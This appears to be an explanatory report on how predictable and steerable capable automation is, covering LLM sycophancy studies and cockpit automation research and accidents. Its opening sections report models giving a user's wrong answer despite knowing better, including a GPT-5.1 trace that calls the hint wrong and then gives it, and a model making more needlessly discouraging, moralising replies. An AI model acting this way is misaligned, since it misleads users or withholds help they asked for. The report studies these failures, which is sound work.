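If this is right, GPT-3.5 should give in on easier problems, where it can build the bridge. Chang reports that it did so 24% to 32% of the time on a set of 500, but in those runs a second model checked the answers and sent some back. Chang also lists a figure of 0% for GPT-3.5 with this checking system. Without it, GPT-3.5 gave the user's number 68% of the time when answering directly and 87% when reasoning step by step. GPT-4o did so 44% and 54.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time.

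These results fit the prediction about GPT-3.5, but they also show stronger models giving in less on easier problems. The comparison on easier problems is unreliable because only GPT-5.1's prompt included an instruction to trust its verified result over the user's hint. GPT-3.5 had the same instruction on the hard problems, which might explain part of its perfect record there. A fair test would give every model the same prompt on both sets of problems.

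The explanation also fits poorly with how GPT-5.1 failed. According to Chang, in the eight failures the model consistently found the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. In one trace it counted 15 whole numbers that met a condition, said that the user's 7 was incorrect, and answered 7. The model needed no skilful excuse to do this, so the failures look more like the gap between knowing and acting.

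### Less flattery, colder replies

Developers now test models for sycophancy before release. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, based on about 2,900 simulated sessions per model. Anthropic defines sycophancy in this audit as unprompted, excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. As in its other audits, the scores rank models but do not show how often users will encounter sycophancy.

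Sonnet 5 also did best of the Claude models tested on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, so the most capable Claude was not necessarily the most honest. De Marez and colleagues cite a similar result from MASK's creators, who found that scale improved accuracy but not honesty across thirty leading models.

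Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic says this is "potentially linked" to the drop in sycophancy. People who tried the model before release also found it less warm in personal conversations. For someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan, needless discouragement is as much a steering failure as needless praise, but it would look like an improvement on a test that measures only flattery.

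### Capability or training?

Training choices explain more of the trend than capability does. Capability helps most when the question has a factual answer, because a model that reliably answers correctly is less likely to change its answer when a user disagrees. Even on these questions, size reliably helped only after instruction training. Perez and colleagues found that larger models agree with users more, but they used questions of opinion, where extra knowledge does less to prevent agreement.

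The evidence suggests that capitulation and social validation depend mainly on the data and rewards that developers choose. Both behaviors changed substantially during training while the number of parameters stayed the same, and the direction of later changes varied between training recipes. But this evidence comes mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies isolates the effect of size on social validation. A user can reasonably expect a stronger model to be more helpful for checking a date in a lease, but has much less reason to expect this when asking whether they treated their landlord fairly.

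## What happened when cockpit automation became more capable?

The AI tests described so far don't measure whether operators can predict what a system will do. Aviation researchers have studied this question since the 1980s, when airliners gained computers that could fly most of a journey. The automation surprised the pilots in their studies, even though they were trained and used these systems for a living.

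### How an airliner flies itself

A simple autopilot holds a heading or an altitude, while a *flight management system* can follow a whole route. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the system on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type the route, altitudes and speeds they want into a keyboard unit, and the computer works out a path and flies it. When an air traffic controller asks for something different, pilots often use a second panel instead. They dial in a new heading, speed, altitude or rate of climb, then press a button to choose how the autopilot will reach it.

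These buttons select *modes*. A mode is a state that determines how the system responds to a given input or situation. For example, a pilot can climb to the same altitude in either of two modes. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of climb the pilot has chosen. In level change mode, it holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary.

The system can also change mode by itself. Suppose a pilot dials in 10,000 feet and a climb of 3,000 feet a minute, which is more than the engines can sustain. As the aircraft slows, the system switches from vertical speed to level change to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb suddenly drops. Near 10,000 feet it switches again to level off and hold the altitude. If a controller then allows a climb to 15,000 feet, the pilot has to both dial in the new altitude and select a climbing mode again.

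In this example, the pilot chose one mode and the automation activated at least two others. A mode change that the operator did not directly command is called an *indirect mode change*. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active, but a pilot can miss them. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do. It often leads to an *automation surprise*, an event in which the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. The surprise can come minutes after the confusion begins, because the aircraft may behave as expected until it reaches the point where the active mode differs from the one the pilot has in mind.

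Pilots had a lot to keep track of. The 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude. By 2004, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in cloud, with 96 people on board. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320. The pilots had planned a different approach and switched to avoid a delay. While preparing for the new one, the captain noted that it required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

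A320 pilots could set a descent either as an angle, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate, in vertical speed mode. They used the same knob for both, and the number appeared in the same window. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains the problem in *Airbus A320-111*. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33".

The two settings produce very different descents. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives 800 feet a minute as the rate that corresponds to 3.3 degrees at normal approach speed. The conversion is:

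*descent rate = speed over the ground × tangent of the descent angle*

An aircraft flying at 137 knots on a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet a minute, because it covers about 13,900 feet a minute and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058. Descending at 3,300 feet a minute at the same speed takes an angle of more than 13 degrees.

The aircraft descended at an average of 3,300 feet a minute. About 30 seconds after the descent began, the captain said they needed to watch it. About 15 seconds later, the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 people. On a normal approach, it would have been at about 4,300 feet there, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

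The Commission of Investigation concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The evidence didn't directly establish what the pilots had selected, so the commission worked backwards from the steep descent. It repeatedly divided the possible causes into two groups, then eliminated the groups that were inconsistent with evidence such as the flight recordings and the wreckage.

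The FAA summarises the two explanations that remained. It was "quite probable" that the pilots had set the wrong number or misunderstood which mode was active, perhaps because they forgot to change it or tried and failed. A fault in the control panel was "very improbable". Confusion between 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet a minute is therefore the most likely explanation, but the commission did not prove it. Some later accounts, such as Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, present it as fact.

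The controller's directions also left the pilots little time to prepare for the descent. The pilots communicated poorly, omitted standard callouts, and concentrated on lining up with the runway. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground.

If the most likely explanation is right, the autopilot obeyed its settings exactly. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, it complied perfectly but failed to carry out the pilots' intent. The pilots could have seen the mistake, because the panel and the main flight display both showed the active mode, but the most prominent difference in the window was a decimal point. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* records that, within a month, French authorities had warned airlines about confusing the two modes. Airbus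 later added two zeros to the display, so that it would read "-3300".

### Surprises on ordinary flights

Pilots had been reporting surprises for years before the crash. Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. According to Sarter and Woods' summary, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Wiener found that the most common questions in these cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, and what it would do next.

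Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to respond to the same two statements and to describe specific surprises. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of respondents said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes or features they did not understand. Both answers were less common among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft. Pilots who had surprises to describe may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

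In one of the stories, a controller had told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The pilots worked out the cause and started the descent themselves. The computer then tried to get back to its planned path by descending at 6,000 feet a minute, which triggered an air traffic control alert.

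This surprise began with an omission that had no visible effect until the aircraft reached the planned descent point. Other surprises came from indirect mode changes, which pilots reported 28 times, most often describing the switch from vertical speed to level change. The largest group of complaints about automatic descents, with 38 reports, concerned how the computer calculated and followed its path. Many of these pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they couldn't anticipate what it would do to stay on it.

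### What pilots did not know they did not know

Surveys can only find gaps that people know they have, so Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots to fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering an altitude restriction.

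The pilots had much more trouble with unusual situations. Before take-off, the experimenters asked them how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, keeps pushing the throttles forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did knew the procedure but not the reason for it.

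The pilots also had to say how they would cancel the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn and change altitude. Only three pilots could name all three methods that worked, and 14 suggested at least one that did not. Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

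One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flights rarely expose such gaps because pilots can rely on a few familiar modes. Sarter and Woods built the test around problems they had already identified, and many of the tasks involved describing an action instead of performing it. The results therefore show that experienced pilots had serious knowledge gaps, but not how often those gaps cause trouble on real flights.

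### Does more complex automation make pilots worse at explaining it?

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested understanding at several levels of complexity. They described five events in which a correctly working system had surprised its pilots, and asked airline pilots to explain them. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of the events. The table shows the percentage of pilots who gave only correct explanations.

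| What the aircraft did | What explains it | Pilots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway | The turn was too sharp, as it would be in manual flight | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the earlier altitude | 49% |
| Did not turn just after take-off | The autopilot delays turns until a certain height | 48% |
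| Did not turn towards a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the computer's stored route | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits on a programmed descent | The computer's descent calculations depend on position, height and speed | 21% |

Pilots did best when the problem was the same for the autopilot as it would have been for them flying by hand, and worst when the answer depended on stored data and calculations they couldn't see. Experience made no clear difference, although the captains in the sample averaged over 9,000 hours in automated aircraft.

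This is some of the most direct evidence that people understand automation less well as it takes on more complicated work. But there were only five events, and they also differed in how familiar they were and how much detail the descriptions gave, so we can't be sure that complexity caused the whole difference. Pilots might also do worse at predicting an event than at explaining it afterwards, because nobody has told them that something odd is about to happen.

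### From wrong selections to missed changes

More capable automation also changed the mistakes pilots made. Sarter and Woods describe early systems as having few modes, which changed only when an operator acted. Typical errors were selecting the wrong mode or entering a value meant for a different mode. The effects usually appeared quickly enough for the operator to correct the error.

Later systems could fly long sequences without further instructions, and could change mode because of altitude, speed or something a pilot had entered much earlier. Pilots could now make a serious mistake by failing to notice a change and intervene.

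Rosenkrans describes two incidents from 2007 that show the difference. The first officer of a DC-9, an older type of airliner, was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. An alarm sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too high, and the first officer corrected the error. On a newer Boeing 737-700, turbulence from another aircraft caused the system to leave the mode that was turning the plane to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, by which time the plane was about 70 degrees off course.

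The 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore involved an indirect mode change. Sarter and Woods report that a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection also put the autopilot into open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the system ignores altitude limits that pilots programmed earlier. The pilots realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

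Pilots of advanced aircraft still had to guard against the older kind of error as well as the newer one. The Strasbourg crash most likely happened because the pilots of an A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time, made an ordinary wrong selection.

Sarter and Woods then studied the A320 directly. They collected accounts of surprises from its pilots, and later observed pilots in a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a whole flight. They found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable, probably because the aircraft did more on its own.

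Other experiments confirm that pilots often miss indirect mode changes. In a 1995 simulator study that Rosenkrans cites, researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. Although each change appeared on the display as normal, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. The main flight display on Boeing aircraft briefly draws a green box around a new mode, but Boeing's research found that pilots missed 30% to 40% of these changes.

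Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight and found that the pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A brighter label might help pilots notice the mode but would do little to help them understand its effects.

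None of these studies compared the same pilots in simple and advanced cockpits, so they don't show how much the total number of surprises rose. They are stronger evidence that pilots had more opportunities to miss a change, because a pilot has to predict or notice each automatic mode change, and a system that only responds to commands doesn't make any.

### Strong automation with weak feedback

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". They argue that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without having just been instructed to, users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

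Feedback can be weak even when the information is available. A 737-300 pilot could usually find out what the system was doing by combining the mode labels, the numbers on the control panel, the route on the map and various pages in the computer, but this took time and attention. Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had less time to recover.

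The automation also tends to help most when pilots are least busy and add work when they are busiest, a pattern Wiener called "clumsy automation". In cruise, when pilots have time to spare, the automation requires little input. During an approach, a controller may change the runway or the altitude several times, and each change can require the pilots to choose another mode, enter new data and check what the system will do with it.

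Woods and Sarter see these accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines. They reject both the reply from some designers that the aircraft had worked as intended and pilots had misused them, and the view of some critics that there was too much automation. If they are right, pilots might not have to give up automation to regain control. A powerful system could still be easy to direct if its pilots understood it and could see what it was about to do.

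However, greater power can make coordination harder, because each new mode gives pilots more to learn and more interactions to track, and gives designers more to fit on the displays. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the available training time. Pilots often learned a set number of basic modes in training and picked up the rest on the job. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make the automation much simpler, because it has to handle a complicated and changing environment with little help.

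Greater capability had mixed effects on steering for pilots. Automation made flying more precise and efficient, but pilots found it harder to see what the automation was doing and to predict what it would do.

### Too much trust, or too little knowledge?

Researchers still disagree about what happens in a pilot's mind before an automation surprise, and the answer affects which remedies would help. De Boer and Dekker compare two models in *Models of Automation Surprise*. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, people come to trust automation that works well for a long time. They become complacent, pay less attention to it, and miss signs that something is wrong. The model compares how people divide their attention with an ideal, and suggests that they need to become more resistant to complacency.

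Rankin, Woltjer and Field argue that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and may overlook signs that don't fit. A surprise is the moment when pilots realise that their understanding is wrong and have to revise it. On this view, they need practice with ambiguous situations and a better grasp of how the automation behaves in different circumstances.

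De Boer and Dekker tested the two models with a survey of 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands. Of these, 180 described their most recent surprise. The models make different predictions about what those pilots should report.

| | If excessive trust is the cause | If mistaken understanding is the cause | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the surprise | Often falls sharply | Need not fall | 59% reported no change, and 9% a large fall |
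| Who notices the problem | Often an alarm or another pilot | Often the pilot concerned | 89% noticed it themselves |
| Main cause | Overtrust and poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the system | 63% named a system malfunction |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the results favour the second model. The finding on trust supports it most clearly. The finding on who noticed the problem is weaker evidence, because the survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and pilots who remember doing that will usually have noticed the problem themselves.

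The evidence on causes is also less decisive than it seems. De Boer and Dekker treat the reported malfunctions as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. This is plausible, but some of the systems may really have malfunctioned, as the pilots reported. De Boer and Dekker also say that only 12% named excessive trust or complacency, but that figure is its share of the 315 causes named, and pilots could name several. Pilots named it in 38 of the 180 events, or 21%. Misunderstanding the system probably explains more surprises than excessive trust does, but both may contribute to the same event.

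Pilots in the survey experienced about three surprises a year, or roughly one every 110 flights for the typical respondent, who made 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

Most of the surprises that pilots notice and remember are therefore harmless. The survey can't count mode changes that pilots never noticed, and the Boeing research suggests there are many.

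## Does more automation weaken operators in general, and did it make flying less safe?

The pilots' surprises might have come from how aircraft makers designed one kind of cockpit. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the trouble lies in automation itself. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as power stations and chemical works, where computers run the equipment and operators monitor it.

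### What automation leaves for the operator

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks. Operators also have to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which makes the difficult parts harder.

One reason is that skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer run the process, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and won't know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. They also usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than routine control.

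Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time for this.

Later tests of airline pilots suggest that thinking skills weaken more easily than manual skills. Pilots who seldom flew by hand could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next.

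Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

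When a computer makes decisions because it makes them better or faster than people do, the operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions may not be able to tell whether to approve them.

The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so Bainbridge suggested that their operators may need the most training. In 1983 some people were already concerned that automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

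Her paper is mostly argument, and some of the experiments it cites found that automation helped operators. In one, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulation, although people did better by hand on a single simple task. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned less in abnormal flying conditions but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it by hand.

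### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help while it works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them and Huiyang Li had tested for the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

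The meta-analysis divided automation into four stages. In a hospital, for example, a system could draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automatic pump. Each stage can also be automated at different levels. A system that offers a doctor several treatments has a lower level than one that picks one and proceeds unless the doctor objects. Other things being equal, a later stage or a higher level counted as more automation.

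This coding puts systems in order but doesn't say how far apart they are. The researchers therefore ranked the systems within each experiment, with manual work at zero, and ranked the results in the same way. They treated results as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant. Then they compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form, without ties, is:

*tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

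An experiment with three systems gives three pairs to compare. If performance is better with the more automated system in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 means performance always improves with more automation, and −1 means it always gets worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments showing the expected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
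| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. The benefit to routine performance is the clearest result. The losses in situation awareness and in performance after a breakdown are statistically significant but less consistent, and the drop in workload is weaker still. Some situation awareness scores were based on operators' mistakes, such as following bad advice, so they don't directly measure what operators understood.

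### Giving information and choosing actions

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose what to do. In these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

A likely explanation is that choosing an action forces people to think about the situation. A doctor who picks a treatment has to consider the symptoms, compare the options and predict how the patient will respond, while a doctor who approves a recommendation can skip much of this. If the system then fails, the doctor who relied on its recommendations has to work out what is wrong with the patient before carrying on. People also tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they were given.

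But the evidence for the −0.90 is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the research group of Dietrich Manzey, one of the meta-analysis's four authors. The researchers also identified the boundary after seeing the results, so it needs testing with new data.

Automation that only provides information can cause problems too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task with two aids. One highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and the other provided a higher degree of automation. People were worse at noticing the second aid's failures when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

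### Do trained professionals show the same trade-off?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear power crews, using a full-scale control room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer assistance, and had to deal with a pressure relief valve that stuck open.

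With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They were no worse at handling the fault, and their workload didn't fall.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the valve failed while the computer assistant kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself stops working or gives bad advice. A more capable assistant might well help a crew cope with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning also hadn't measured routine performance, so they could test only one side of the trade-off.

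The two groups also disagree about the measure of situation awareness. After each exercise, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought that the experiment might have had too few crews to detect an effect, and that the researchers gave too little weight to the crews' reports of having more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

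In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more exercises, which made the test considerably more sensitive, and still found no effect on response times or task performance. The extra data largely answers the objection about the number of crews, but the assistant still hadn't failed in any of the exercises.

In real accidents, it can be hard to say whether the automation or something else failed. If a sensor gives a false reading and the software responds as its designers intended, an engineer may say the automation worked, but the pilot still has to handle an aircraft doing the wrong thing. Experiments in which the automation just stops don't reproduce this situation.

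Experiments also tend to include several failures in one session. People often miss the first and do better on later ones, whereas a pilot may encounter a particular failure only once in a career. The experiments could underestimate how badly people cope with a rare failure. The lumberjack effect has reasonable support in simplified tasks done by novices, but there is too little evidence to say how far it applies to professionals, a question Wickens and colleagues themselves call open.

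### Did flying become less safe?

Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that the rate of fatal accidents has fallen steadily over the long term while air traffic has grown. If automation had weakened pilots by more than it helped them, the rate should have risen as airlines bought more automated aircraft. In 2025, airlines had eight fatal accidents in about 38.7 million flights, or one in every 4.8 million, according to International Air Transport Association (IATA) figures in newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

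Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their technology. The third introduced electronic displays and flight management systems like the one on the Boeing 737-300. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and added fly-by-wire controls, in which computers use the pilot's inputs to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. It also added *flight envelope protection*, which stops pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by flying too slowly.

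Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* compares how often these generations had fatal accidents in which pilots lost control in flight. The rate is 91% lower for the fourth generation than for the third. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal accidents of this kind in the last decade.

This is good evidence that some automation makes flying safer, because envelope protection is designed to prevent this type of accident. It also shows that taking some control away from pilots can help them. But Airbus makes fourth-generation aircraft and has an interest in showing that they are safer. The comparison also covers only one type of accident. In 2025, an Air India Boeing 787, another fly-by-wire aircraft, crashed, killing 241 people on board.

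The generations differ in more than their automation. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average, and the airlines that fly them may have better maintenance and training. Accident rates can differ widely between airlines. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to InTravel Report (2026). These figures include non-fatal accidents. They don't prove that the audits prevented accidents, since safer airlines may be more likely to join the register and to fly newer aircraft.

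Flying also became safer for reasons that have little to do with how much an aircraft flies itself. Engines became more reliable, weather forecasts and air traffic control improved, airlines trained pilots in better simulators, and investigators learned from each crash. Ground proximity warnings, which the Air Inter A320 that crashed near Strasbourg lacked, are a form of automation, but they give pilots information and leave them to act on it. We can't tell from the accident figures how much of the improvement came from each change, only that any harm from pilots' weaker understanding was smaller than the combined benefits.

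### Two failures that pilots were not ready for

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

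French investigators found that the pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and that they never recognised the stall. The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell too low for the computers to accept as valid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The A330 is a fourth-generation aircraft, so its protection had made this type of accident much less likely on ordinary flights. But the pilots lost that protection just as they had to take over, much as Bainbridge had warned.

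The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft began with MCAS, software that pilots knew too little about. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a false reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots fought it without knowing what it was, and all 189 people on board died.

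Boeing then told airlines how pilots could cut the electric power that MCAS used to move part of the tail. When the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the pilots cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. All 157 people on board died. The pilots needed to know about the problem and also have a way to correct it that worked at that speed.

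### Drivers of partly automated cars

Some cars can steer, hold their speed and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. This is close to the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Drivers also get far less training than pilots and may have only seconds to react. Studies of partial automation disagree about its effects, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to carry out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Many driving experiments test the same kind of situation, in which the car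 suddenly hands control back to the driver, so they may miss other ways these systems fail.

### Safety and understanding can move in opposite directions

In de Boer and Dekker's survey, pilots reported about one automation surprise every 110 flights, or roughly 9,000 per million flights, while the worldwide accident rate in 2025 was 1.32 per million. The two figures describe different groups of pilots, but surprises are thousands of times more common than accidents. Pilots could be surprised much more or less often without visibly changing the accident rate.

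Accidents can even become rarer while pilots get worse at taking over. For accidents that happen when pilots have to step in and fail:

*accident rate = chance that pilots have to step in × chance that they fail when they do*

Suppose pilots of an older aircraft have to rescue it once in 1,000 flights and fail 1% of the time, which results in one accident per 100,000 flights. A more automated aircraft needs rescuing only once in 100,000 flights, but its pilots have had less practice and fail 20% of the time, which results in one accident per 500,000 flights. The newer aircraft has one-fifth as many accidents per flight, even though its pilots are 20 times more likely to fail when they have to rescue it.

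These numbers are invented, but they show how accident statistics and Bainbridge's argument can both be right. A passenger should choose the newer of the two aircraft, but an airline that wants to know whether its pilots can still take over has to test them on the rare failures, because the accident rate doesn't measure that ability.

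## Can people predict and direct a more capable model?

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an ordinary operator could have predicted the model's answers, or could have got the model to produce them at all. Finding that out requires experiments with people.

### Guessing what a model can do from a few answers

Operators can't test a model on everything, so they try it on a few jobs and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected almost 19,000 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of test.

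Predictions can go wrong because a model's skills don't come in the order people expect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly tracked players' positions in a puzzle about a football team, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

In theory, a stronger model can be less accurate in use because users overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. After trying both, a user recognizes that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it ten arithmetic questions, which it gets right. The user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it ten questions of each type. It gets 20 out of 30. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the first.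 Whether the user is worse off depends on whether the ten wrong answers do more harm than the ten extra right answers do good.

To see how real models compare, the researchers used a score that can give mistakes extra weight. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will answer correctly:

*score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)*

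A larger α represents a more cautious user. Someone who hands over a question when they are at least 50% confident has an α of 1, and someone who insists on 99% has an α of 99. The researchers then divided by the highest possible score, so the results run from 0 to 1.

With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. With α at 99, Alpaca had the best score, at 0.392, and GPT-4 the worst, at 0.379.

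This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap is tiny and the confidence figures are estimates from a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model being evaluated gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible score removes any credit for getting fewer wrong. The result therefore means that people trusted GPT-4 slightly more on the questions it got wrong than they trusted Alpaca on the questions it got wrong. A cautious user could still have been harmed less by using GPT-4, because it makes fewer mistakes.

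### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

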